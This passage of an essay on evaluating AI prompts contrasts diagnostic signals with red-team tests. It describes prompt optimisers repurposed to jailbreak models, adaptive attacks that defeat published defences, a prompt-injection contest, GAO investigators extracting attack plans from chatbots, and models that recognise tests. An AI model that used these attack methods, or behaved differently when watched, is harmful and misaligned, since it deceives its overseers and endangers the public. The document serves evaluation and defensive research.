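| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Stability over ten runs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |

(The stability figures treat the two decisions as completely dissimilar, and the likelihood figures treat each decision as a single token.)

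Only the likelihood distinguishes a good prompt from a bad one here, and calculating it requires the correct answer. The shop has correct answers for its 200 test requests but not for a new customer's message.

An older use of mutual information avoids part of this problem. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) chose between prompt templates by the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers, estimated over many inputs. A template that made the assistant refuse everyone would score zero, because the answer would never depend on the request. The formula in *Knowing How to Edit*, applied to the kettle alone, would give the same template the maximum gain of 1 bit. But the older measure still can't detect an assistant that consistently approves the wrong requests and refuses the right ones.

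Such confident mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its most likely answer. In two families of open models, now some generations old, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

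A detector that looks for disagreement between samples is unlikely to find errors that the model repeats in every sample. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. When one 14-billion-parameter model was consistently wrong, a larger model from another family consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

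### Predicting success without running the prompt

Running a prompt ten times for every question would be slow, so Chen and colleagues trained an evaluator, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict the four signals from a question and a prompt. It also predicts whether the prompt will succeed, and was right 83.7% of the time on prompts it hadn't been trained on. An earlier type of evaluator was right 69% of the time, even when given the true values of the signals.

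When the evaluator predicts failure, the system calculates how strongly each predicted signal affected that result. It then checks the prompt for the faults associated with the most influential signals, rewrites it and evaluates it again. No correct answer is available at this stage, so even the likelihood has to be predicted.

The 83.7% partly reflects the evaluator's ability to recognise hard questions. Query entropy had the largest weight of the four signals, at 33%, but it is the same for every prompt for a given question, so it can't show which of those prompts is better. Each question also had several prompts, and the paper describes dividing the prompts, not the questions, between training and validation, so the evaluator may have trained on other prompts for the questions it was validated on.

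The rewritten prompts usually helped. The researchers compared their method with four other optimisers on eight tasks, using three models for seven of the tasks and only GPT-4o for the eighth. Their method had the highest accuracy in 15 of the 22 comparisons, tied for the highest in two and lost in five. The table shows some of the largest gains and all of the losses.

| Task | Model | No optimisation | Chen and colleagues | Best other optimiser |
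|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal definitions | Llama 3 8B | 55% | 70% | 63% |
| Legal definitions | GPT-4o | 83% | 90% | 86% |
| Medical questions | GPT-4o | 51% | 57% | 54% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | GPT-4o | 58% | 69% | 71% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 65% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science | Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Who is lying? | Llama 3 8B | 66% | 69% | 74% |
| Who is lying? | Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 68% | 73% |

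Each test had at most about 100 questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The gain in medicine is encouraging because the evaluator's training included no medical questions. In the last row, the method did slightly worse than no optimisation.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a small model and GPT-4o was much larger than any gain an optimiser could produce. They also say their signals don't cover safety, the cost of longer prompts or how easy a prompt is to read and control. The shop could use the signals to improve decisions on ordinary returns, but would need separate tests to check whether the new prompt resists a customer with a worn coat.

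### Rules that help one task and harm another

An edit to a prompt can fix the fault it was meant to fix and cause a different one. Commey tested this by adding general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tests had 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting information in a strict data format, answering from supplied documents with citations (the retrieval task), and following instructions such as those about length and layout. A case passed only if the answer met every requirement.

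| Model and task | Original prompt | With generic rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5, retrieval | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Llama 3, retrieval | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The same rules that sharply lowered Qwen's retrieval score greatly improved its extraction score and slightly raised Llama's retrieval score. Prompt-writing advice that works for one task or model may therefore fail on another. Commey also tried guidance that told the models to keep to each task's format and sources. Even then, Qwen's retrieval score fell to 21 and Llama's to 16.

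The drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be explained by chance in which cases were chosen, but Qwen may not have given 17 more wrong answers. The retrieval test checked for citation marks and expected words, not whether the documents supported the answer, so an answer with the right facts but no citation would fail. The study also ran each case only once, on two small models, and many cases were generated from templates. It is good evidence that an edit can have side effects, but weak evidence of how large they would be for the shop.

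### A test set that grows with the prompt

A fixed test can find side effects only in the kinds of request it contains. Lee and Kahng, whose paper appeared at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, built a system that adds new cases to the test whenever the user finds a failure. Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions:

1. A language model reads the current prompt and invents requests that it may not cover clearly, such as how to manage a credit score while looking for a job. The chatbot refuses, treating this as a question about employment.
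2. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and writes down why: questions about credit scores are always in scope.
3. The system generates three similar requests, and the developer labels the answers to see whether the reason applies to them too.
4. The system proposes a new rule for the prompt, which the developer can accept, change or reject.
5. All the new cases join the test set, and the system runs the new prompt on the whole set and shows its answers beside the old ones. A model judge gives provisional verdicts that the developer can correct.

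The written reason is a diagnostic signal, and it is checked against similar requests before it becomes a rule. In simulations with fixed moderation policies, one round of the full process raised accuracy from 40% to 50%, compared with only 43% without the reasons and similar requests. Over eight rounds, accuracy rose from 41% to 59%, with most of the gain in the first round.

Lee and Kahng then had 16 people write moderation rules for online comments, once with the full system and once with a plain prompt editor. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each task and then labelled 20 real comments according to the policy they had intended. The models' decisions matched those labels better with the full system, averaging an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56 with the plain editor. (F1 combines the share of flagged comments that broke the policy with the share of policy-breaking comments that the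 model flagged.) Participants also built larger test sets with the full system, averaging 14 cases instead of 8, and 52% of those cases exposed a failure at some point, compared with 27% with the plain editor.

The difference in F1 was statistically significant, but the plain editor lacked the generated cases, the suggested rules and the structured process. So the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from letting the test set grow.

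A growing test set also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose the shop adds 20 difficult requests to its original 200, and its current prompt gets 10 of them right. The score falls from 92% to 88%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The shop should run the old and new prompts on the same 220 requests to see whether an edit helped. It should also keep reporting the result on ordinary requests separately, preferably using a fresh sample that staff haven't studied while editing.

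## Do red-team tests and diagnostic signals measure different things?

Suppose the shop is choosing between two new system prompts for its assistant. Prompt A gets 92% of the 200 ordinary requests right. Many of its errors are refusals of honest claims, such as one from a customer who has already thrown away a teapot that arrived cracked. Prompt B adds a rule to accept a customer's account of a fault unless the shop's records contradict it, and gets 95% right. A red team then has ten conversations for each of 40 attack goals. It reaches 10% of the goals with prompt A and 40% with prompt B, because the new rule also helps customers who lie about faults.

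The diagnostic signals would probably have favoured B. Staff who sorted A's errors by cause would have found the wrongly refused claims and written the new rule to fix them. On those requests, the rule would make the right answer more likely and the decisions more consistent. But the 200 requests all came from ordinary customers, so none of these measurements would have shown what happens when someone invents a fault.

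The evidence for B's weakness is also stronger than the evidence for its advantage. B got six more requests right than A out of 200, which could be chance. The red team reached 16 goals with B and four with A, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

### Who holds which part of the argument

Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, list eight lessons from their work, one of which is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark runs many models on the same dataset, which makes them easy to compare. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm, as well as risks that depend on where a product is used. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, and no general dataset covers the dangers of both. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. *Reality Check* (2025),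 a paper on how to evaluate AI's effects in the real world, also treats red-teaming as a complement to conventional evaluation, one that can check whether safety measures work.

Both works compare red-teaming with benchmarks, which score a model, but neither compares it with the signals that help someone rewrite a prompt. An argument that red-teaming also differs from those signals has to combine premises that different researchers hold.

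One premise is that an ordinary score is an average, while an attacker looks for the worst result. Agrawal and colleagues, who created the prompt optimiser GEPA, draw this contrast when they recommend automated searches for adversarial prompts. Another premise is that an opponent reacts to the system under test, while ordinary inputs don't. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) object to fixed collections of harmful prompts because using them assumes an attacker who never adapts. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same point.

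The last premise is that a diagnostic signal shows what to edit, while a red-team finding shows that a claim about the system is false. Chen and colleagues support the first half because they chose their four signals to show where and how to change a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues support the second half by pointing out that after a prompt has produced a harmful reply, a red team may still not know how often it would do so, why it worked or which other prompts would have the same effect. One forbidden refund disproves the claim that the assistant never pays one, even if nobody can explain why it was paid.

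If all these premises are true, neither kind of measurement can replace the other. This conclusion is part of the reconstruction, and some premises support it more strongly than others.

### What each test estimates

Let s be the system prompt and M(s, x) the assistant's reply to a request x. The estimand of an ordinary test is

accuracy(s) = E_{x∼D}[c(x, M(s, x))]

where D is the distribution of ordinary requests and c is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. For a red-team test, the estimand could be

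vulnerability(s) = max_π P_{g∼G}(π reaches g against s within budget K)

where G is the distribution of attack goals and π is any strategy that the threat model allows. A strategy can choose each message in the light of the assistant's earlier replies.

The second formula also averages over everything attackers might want, and takes the worst case only over how they pursue it. "Average against worst case" is therefore a slightly loose description of the difference, and it doesn't fit a one-shot attack success rate with fixed attacks at all, because that involves no search.

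A clearer difference is that the opponent reacts to the system being tested. The distribution D stays the same whichever system prompt the shop uses, so it is fair to test A and B on the same 200 requests. The red team's best strategy π, however, depends on s. If the red team had developed its attacks against A and replayed the successful ones against B, it would have reached at most four goals and missed B's main weakness. In a fair comparison, the red team has the same budget for each prompt and can develop new attacks against it.

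The two quantities also differ in how well a test can estimate them. Accuracy on a random sample of requests may be too high or too low, and a larger sample reduces the error. A red team tries only some of the possible strategies, so if its judge is right and its goals are representative, its success rate will on average be no higher than the true maximum. More testing can raise the estimate, but it can't show that no better strategy exists.

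Test conditions can also make the estimate too high. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against AI agents. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to attacks of this kind in which the attacker and the agent each have a single turn.

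In the same contest, the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant over time, which is some evidence that contestants did not steadily improve. But they could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked, so some may have improved on one scenario and then started again on another without raising the overall rate.

Even with perfect estimates of both quantities, the shop would need to know how many attackers to expect. Suppose a wrong decision on an ordinary request costs it $10 and a forbidden refund costs $100. For every 10,000 ordinary requests, B makes 300 fewer errors than A, which saves $3,000. If each attacker pursues one goal as skilfully as the red team, B costs an extra 0.30 × $100 = $30 per attacker. B is therefore cheaper if there are fewer than 100 attackers per 10,000 ordinary requests.

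That calculation treats the number of attackers as fixed, but B's weakness might attract more. If someone posted a working trick online and 500 people tried it, B would cost $15,000 more in forbidden refunds and still save only $3,000 on ordinary requests.

### Ordinary ability and robustness as two traits

The example of A and B shows that ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks can come apart. To find out how often they do, researchers can borrow item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. In its common form, a person has an ability θ, and each question, or item, has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the item separates strong candidates from weak ones. The probability of a right answer is

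P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance.

Stanford AIMS Lab extends this to two traits. System j has an ordinary ability θ_j and a robustness ρ_j, and its chance of doing well on item i is

P_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i θ_j + r_i ρ_j − b_i)))

A model does well on an item by deciding correctly on an ordinary request or by resisting an attack. The weights a_i and r_i describe how much item i depends on each trait. For an ordinary request, r_i is close to zero. For an attack, r_i is large and a_i may be small or moderate.

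As a rough illustration, suppose every item has a difficulty of 0, a weight of 1 on its own trait and a weight of 0 on the other. A's accuracy of 92% then corresponds to an ordinary ability of 2.4, and B's accuracy of 95% to 2.9. A resists 90% of attack goals, which corresponds to a robustness of 2.2, and B resists 60%, which corresponds to 0.4.

If a statistical model has only one trait and every item has a positive discrimination, the system with more of that trait has a better chance on every item. B could then do better on ordinary requests and worse against attacks only by luck. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) assumes one trait within safety testing and gives each language model a single "safety ability".

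One pair of prompts can't show how the traits are related in general. If ability and robustness rose together across most systems, an ordinary score would predict red-team results fairly well, and pairs like A and B would be rare. If the traits were unrelated, an ordinary score wouldn't help predict red-team results. If they were negatively correlated, choosing the prompt with the best ordinary score would tend to make the assistant easier to attack. The premises about averages and opponents are compatible with all three cases.

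Stanford AIMS Lab therefore calls the correlation an empirical quantity. Its textbook illustrates a weak correlation with simulated data, which shows how the model works but isn't evidence about real systems.

### Measured correlations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two traits in real models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which plots models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, against their resistance to attacks from a public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest of this kind, in which people attacked AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces, in conversation and through hidden instructions. AISI found an R² of 0.097, so a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation has a magnitude of about 0.31, which would not differ significantly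 from zero with fewer than about 40 models.

AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. In that case, the correlation between capability and robustness would rise if the companies with the most capable models all invested heavily in defence, even though neither trait causes the other.

Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness across 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with 0.5% of attack attempts succeeding, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the most vulnerable, at 8.5%. All 13 were leading models of their time, and a narrow range of ability usually makes a correlation look weaker, so a sample that included much less capable models might give a different result.

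*Safetywashing* (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. For two older benchmarks that alter ordinary language questions to mislead a model, scores on the original questions had a 61.7% correlation with capability, and altering the questions did little to weaken it. Jailbreak benchmarks gave different results. The two-trait model thus seems more useful for malicious instructions than for typos and rewording, where more capable language models are often more robust.

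Safety may also consist of several traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One trait accounted for 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly, while three traits accounted for 77%. The trait labelled "refusal strictness" correlated at only 0.01 with "truthfulness", the closest thing in the study to ordinary ability. The "truthfulness" label is loose, however, because one of its two benchmarks consists of requests that a model should refuse.

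Models that refused more harmful requests did tend to do worse on a benchmark of over-refusal. The correlations were strong, between −0.67 and −0.77, on the two benchmarks that best measured refusal strictness. The shop could therefore get different answers depending on which ordinary requests it chooses. If most are simple returns, accuracy may have little to do with robustness. If many are honest claims that resemble fraud, a prompt that resists attacks by refusing a lot will score badly on them, as A did with the teapot.

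These benchmarks used fixed prompts, and each model answered each prompt once, so their measure of refusal strictness doesn't show how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. Resistance may itself be more than one trait. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trained two small models to follow only text that the software had marked as instructions. Their resistance to hidden instructions rose from under 3% to about 80% for one model and 85% for the other. Their resistance to direct attacks and long conversations roughly doubled, but only to 32–37%, because a user who makes a forbidden request isn't hiding an instruction in data.

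A weak correlation between accuracy on ordinary requests and resistance to attacks doesn't mean the shop must sacrifice one for the other. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that rank documents or rate answers. Training against one kind of attack often did little to help them resist another, but they could become more robust without getting worse at their ordinary work. There may well be a third prompt that gets 95% of ordinary requests right and resists 90% of attack goals.

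These studies all compare different models or different training, but none measured how accuracy and robustness vary between system prompts on the same model, which is the comparison the shop has to make.

### What happens when people add rules

A contest among prompt writers comes closer to the shop's problem. *Non-Monotonicity and Catastrophic Risk of Prompt Interventions in Adversarial LLM Control*, an ICLR 2026 paper, covers 29,084 matches between attacking and defending prompts by 247 participants, including more than 1,000 revisions in which participants added text to their prompts. The median change in score after these additions was zero. Between 11% and 17% of them led to a severe collapse, and in the worst cases the prompt lost more than half of its potential score.

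Moderate additions to attacking prompts did less damage than small ones, but very large additions did a lot of damage. Among defending prompts, those of medium length had the worst outcomes after an addition. The effect therefore did not simply grow with the amount of text, and a rule such as "keep it short" would not have avoided the problem.

Adding a rule to a prompt typically made no difference to its score and occasionally did great harm. The paper concludes that adding rules often makes prompts worse, but the median change was zero, so at most half of the additions lowered the score. Even occasional harm matters to the shop, because its staff usually respond to a diagnosis by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The contest suggests that they can't assume the assistant will resist attacks as well after the change.

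The contest is weaker evidence that diagnostic signals and red-team tests measure different things. Its results are match scores, so they don't show whether the same additions would have improved accuracy on ordinary requests. Additions can also cause a collapse when nobody is attacking, as generic rules did in Commey's experiment, so some of the collapses in the contest may have had nothing to do with the opponent. A better experiment would run every version of a prompt on both ordinary requests and fresh attacks, then check how often the two scores moved in opposite directions.

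### Prompt optimisers that attack

If red-teaming and prompt improvement were entirely separate activities, one might expect them to need different tools. Shamsi and colleagues showed that they don't, by using three ordinary prompt optimisers to make models behave dangerously. They had each optimiser look for

s* = argmax_s E_x[J(x, M(s, x))]

where x is a harmful request and J is a danger score from 0 (a safe answer) to 1 (detailed help with serious harm). This is the usual formula for improving a prompt, with danger in place of quality. It searches for the worst system prompt but averages over requests, so it combines both halves of the supposed contrast between average and worst case.

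The optimisers used 150 requests from two public collections, and another model, GPT-5.1, assigned the danger scores. The table gives each model's average score.

| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

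Every optimiser raised every model's score. Qwen looked much safer than Llama with the starting prompt, but was more dangerous than Llama after optimisation with any of the three optimisers. This supports the premise that fixed prompts can be misleading about how a model will fare against someone who keeps revising them. SIMBA was the most effective optimiser throughout. The paper ranks GEPA second, but MIPROv2 did better than GEPA on Llama and Qwen.

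GPT-5.1 both guided the search and scored the result, so some of the increase could come from prompts that led it to overrate the danger. The researchers read 25 answers and agreed with the scores, which offers some reassurance, but the sample is small. The attack also requires control of the system prompt, which the shop's customers don't have.

*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) uses GEPA in a similar way. Within a fixed number of test runs, GEPA searches for inputs on which two versions of a system give different results, such as a full model and a copy that uses less precise numbers to save computing power. Each run returns a score and a written summary, which GEPA analyzes. The attacker thus relies on diagnostic signals as a prompt writer does, but uses them to improve the attack.

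These experiments show that the search method doesn't distinguish red-team tests from diagnostic signals. The two scores can still measure different things. An optimiser that raises accuracy on refund requests estimates a different quantity from one that raises the danger score, even if both run the same code.

### Attacks that show what to fix

A red-team finding can also show what to edit. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The instructions could include irrelevant facts, but they couldn't contradict the task or leave out anything the model needed. GEPA searched using problems from 2022 to 2024. The resulting prompt lowered accuracy from 76% to 10% on 30 problems from 2025, each run five times.

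The prompt surrounded the formatting instructions with trivia. When the researchers read the answers, they found that most ended with a placeholder copied from those instructions instead of the final number. The model may have solved many of the problems, so the drop in its score is weak evidence of its ability in mathematics. But the attack disproved a claim about the model's reliability and pointed to an obvious fix, which is to replace the placeholder with an example of a finished answer.

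Agrawal and colleagues suggest keeping such prompts as stress tests, as training data or in regression suites, which developers rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. Microsoft's red team works with developers in a similar cycle of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how several rounds helped make the company's Phi-3 models safer. *ACEA* (2026) automates the cycle by having one program attack a model and another defend it. It scores the two programs separately and can give them the outcome of each round as a hint for the next.

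Red-teaming also doesn't always involve an opponent. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate ordinary users who cause harm by accident, and they think such a failure is probably worse than the same harm after a deliberate attack. They once tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts about everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. This test estimates how often a behaviour occurs with ordinary inputs, but they call it red-teaming.

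Red-teaming is hard to separate sharply from ordinary evaluation because the term covers so much. Feffer and colleagues call it a "big-tent idea", and ordinary evaluations can be just as varied. The shop's test of ten writing styles, for example, had no attacker but still reported the worst style as well as the average.

### Measuring and using

The same tools, and even the same failures, can serve both purposes, so one could argue that diagnostic signals and red-team findings differ only in how people use them. On this view, a successful attack is a diagnostic signal when staff use it to rewrite the prompt and a red-team finding when they use it to decide whether the prompt is safe enough.

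This is right about diagnosis, which is a use of evidence. But the use of a result doesn't determine which quantity it estimates. However the shop uses its score on 200 ordinary requests, that score won't reveal how the assistant treats customers who invent faults. The original argument combines two separate distinctions, which the following table sets out:

| Inputs | Staff want to improve the prompt | Staff want to check a claim about it |
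|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | They sort the errors by cause | They score the prompt on new requests |
| Attacks | They read the successful conversations | A red team makes new attacks on the finished prompt |

People who contrast diagnostic signals with red-team tests usually compare the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right cell, which differ in both row and column. The premises about averages and reacting opponents concern the difference between rows, while the premise about what to edit concerns the difference between columns. That last premise applies to ordinary requests as much as to attacks.

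The columns matter because a test that staff use for tuning is no longer independent. Suppose they read the 16 successful attacks on prompt B and add a rule for each. The red team then repeats its conversations and reaches none of the 40 goals. If the rules address a general weakness, B may now resist most new attacks too. If each rule blocks only the attack it was written for, new attacks may work as often as before. The old attacks all fail in both cases, so repeating them can't show whether B would resist new ones.

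Ordinary tests have the same problem, so developers keep some examples for a final check. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues addressed the general problem in *The reusable holdout*. When analysts repeatedly use results on the same reserved data to choose their next step, those results gradually become unreliable. One remedy is to limit how much each check reveals.

Keeping a red-team test independent takes more work. The shop can replace a used set of ordinary requests by drawing another random sample from its correspondence, but replacing a used set of attacks requires people or programs to study the revised prompt and search again, because the best attack on it may be one that nobody would have tried on the old version. The red team could also divide its goals into two groups, showing staff the full conversations for one group so that they can fix the faults, and reporting only the overall success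 rate for the other.

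## What do a passed and a failed red-team test show?

Suppose the shop writes a third system prompt, and a red team tries 300 attacks on it, picked at random from a large collection. None of them gets a forbidden refund. The assistant has passed, but attacks from the collection may still work occasionally. If one in a thousand succeeded, all 300 attacks in a test like this would usually fail.

### No successes in 300 attacks

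If a randomly chosen attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent ones all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attacks without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is just under 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, the red team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a success.

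A 1% success rate is not very reassuring if attackers can keep trying, because at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed about 39% of the time. The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 failures aren't enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. Suppose the red team had picked only 30 attack texts and sent each one ten times. If every text either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. The bound also rises, from 1% to about 1.3%, if the judge misses a quarter of the successful attacks.

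Even a correct calculation applies only to attacks sampled in the same way as those tested. If the collection contains only single messages in English, the shop has learned nothing about long conversations or messages in Polish.

### Attackers who adapt

A customer who wants money for a worn coat reads the refusal, notices which part of his story the assistant questioned and changes that part. His next message therefore depends on this assistant's reply, while the red team chose its 300 attacks without looking at any replies.

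Let q(a) be the chance that the red team draws attack a, and s(a) the chance that this attack succeeds. The test estimates the average

Σ q(a) s(a)

An attack that always works barely affects this average if the red team is unlikely to draw it. Suppose one in every thousand attacks in the collection always works and the rest never do. In 300 random draws, the red team would find no working attack about 74% of the time. Someone who learned from each refusal might find one in an afternoon, or write a better one that isn't in the collection.

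In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included added prompt instructions, retraining, input filters and hidden checks that an injected instruction would disturb. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which typically used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues tuned stronger searches to each defence, used much more computing power and also recruited human attackers. Their success rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

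The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks behind them, but they were very poor predictions of what a determined opponent could do. The study is strong evidence against trusting a near-zero rate from static attacks alone. It doesn't prove that every defence will fail, since it covered only 12, and some of its methods need access to a model's internals that a shop's customer wouldn't have.

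GAO's covert tests of four chatbots had a similar result on a much smaller scale. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post about the full report, the investigators began with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing their next messages on each chatbot's replies, and eventually got an attack plan from all four. If they had stopped after the prepared prompts, every chatbot would have passed. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts as well as the improvising.

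A red team can put a bound on the success rate of adaptive attackers by sampling attackers instead of attacks. Suppose the shop hires 30 people, gives each of them ten hours and doesn't let them share notes. If none gets a forbidden refund, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 9.5% of similar people would succeed in ten hours. This result is much more useful than 300 failed messages, but it takes 300 hours of work. The bound doesn't cover people with more time or with techniques unknown at the time of the test.

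### Making attacks more expensive

A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Suppose a customer is trying to get a model to grant a forbidden refund worth $150, and each attempt takes him ten minutes. If attempts are independent and 10% succeed, he needs ten attempts on average, so he spends 100 minutes per refund and earns $90 an hour. If a better system prompt cuts the success rate to 1%, he spends nearly 17 hours per refund on average and earns $9 an hour, and most people would give up.

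Anthropic defends its safeguards on similar grounds in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present. The company tries to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that they unlock little, or very expensive to find. It also monitors use to detect and stop successful attacks, and keeps customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. FAR.AI's leaderboard similarly ranks models by the estimated cost of breaking them.

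The results in *The Attacker Moves Second* are consistent with this argument, because a success rate above 90% for a well-funded attacker doesn't show how often an attacker with a tenth of the budget would succeed. But the original tests still don't support a claim about cost, because a defence that stops only static attacks may add very little to the cost of an adaptive one. To support such a claim, a developer has to let attackers adapt and report how their success rate rises with their spending.

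The cost of an attack also deters attackers less when they can share a working trick online, so the shop has to notice a run of similar refunds and fix the weakness quickly. The shop also has to compare that cost with what the attacker stands to gain, because a cost that deters someone seeking a refund on an old coat won't deter a criminal group that expects to earn millions.

### Leaked items and recognised tests

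A pass can become uninformative even if the red team did everything right. Suppose someone publishes the shop's attack goals and conversations, and the company that makes the model later trains on them. The new model may refuse those requests because it has learned those particular examples. The old attacks would all fail, but the 1% bound would apply only to attacks the model had been trained on.

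One way to measure the effect of a leak is to write 80 goals at the same time, publish 40 at random and keep the rest private. If a later model resists 98% of the published goals and 80% of the private ones, a difference in design can't explain the gap. With only 40 goals in each set, some of the gap could be chance, but a gap this large would be good evidence that familiarity had inflated the public score.

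A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test items, because test prompts often look artificial. For example, a fictional customer may have no order history, or may announce a criminal purpose that a real criminal would hide. Meta's model Muse Spark reportedly recognised tests 19.8% of the time on public benchmarks but only 2.0% on internal ones. One plausible reason is that public tests, or discussions of them, had appeared in its training data.

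Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. If a model always refused when it recognised a test, and its recognition rate was 19.8%, about 240 of the 300 attacks would still provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would rise from 1.0% to only about 1.2%. With a recognition rate of 2.0%, the bound would hardly change.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any attack as a test. If it mostly recognises requests for the most serious harm, because those look the most artificial, the test could be almost worthless for those requests. Researchers can also underestimate how often a model recognises a test if they count only the times it says so, since it could recognise one without mentioning it.

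Testing a public service covertly reduces some of these problems. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO ran its tests without the developers' knowledge. According to Brinsa, the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. The companies therefore couldn't prepare their services for the test, although the models might still have recognised that they were being tested.

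### What GAO's successes prove

A successful attack proves that a system can fail in a certain way, but it doesn't show how often the system fails or how much harm would follow. GAO set out to describe how people could misuse commercial AI, and a few successes were enough for that purpose.

In spring 2026, GAO randomly assigned the four most used chatbots to two scenarios. Two received requests about an explosive device, and two about an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each chatbot once. Brinsa explains that they had planned to stop a test when they obtained information that might be feasible, or after 24 working hours if they had obtained none. All four tests ended in less than 12 working hours.

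The investigators then checked the answers instead of counting every detailed reply as dangerous. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and looked into whether buying the materials would trigger reporting requirements. They couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints. Brinsa notes that GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

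This is much better evidence of harm than an automated judge's verdict. It shows that the safeguards of these services did not reliably stop people who had ordinary accounts and used common bypass techniques. FedScoop reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer the companies were not fully in control of their products, and his tests support that claim.

These successes provide less evidence about frequency. One success in one test rules out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate below 5% for that chatbot. Four successes in four tests are more informative, because if the average chance of success across the four had been below about 47%, the investigators would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. These figures describe the chance that a team like GAO's succeeds within 24 working hours, not the chance that a single message gets a dangerous answer.

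According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. GAO, however, succeeded in its only test of ChatGPT. Both results can be correct, because an attacker may need only a few useful answers and can ignore hundreds of refusals. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and a reply that complies with policy on its own may still contribute to a dangerous plan.

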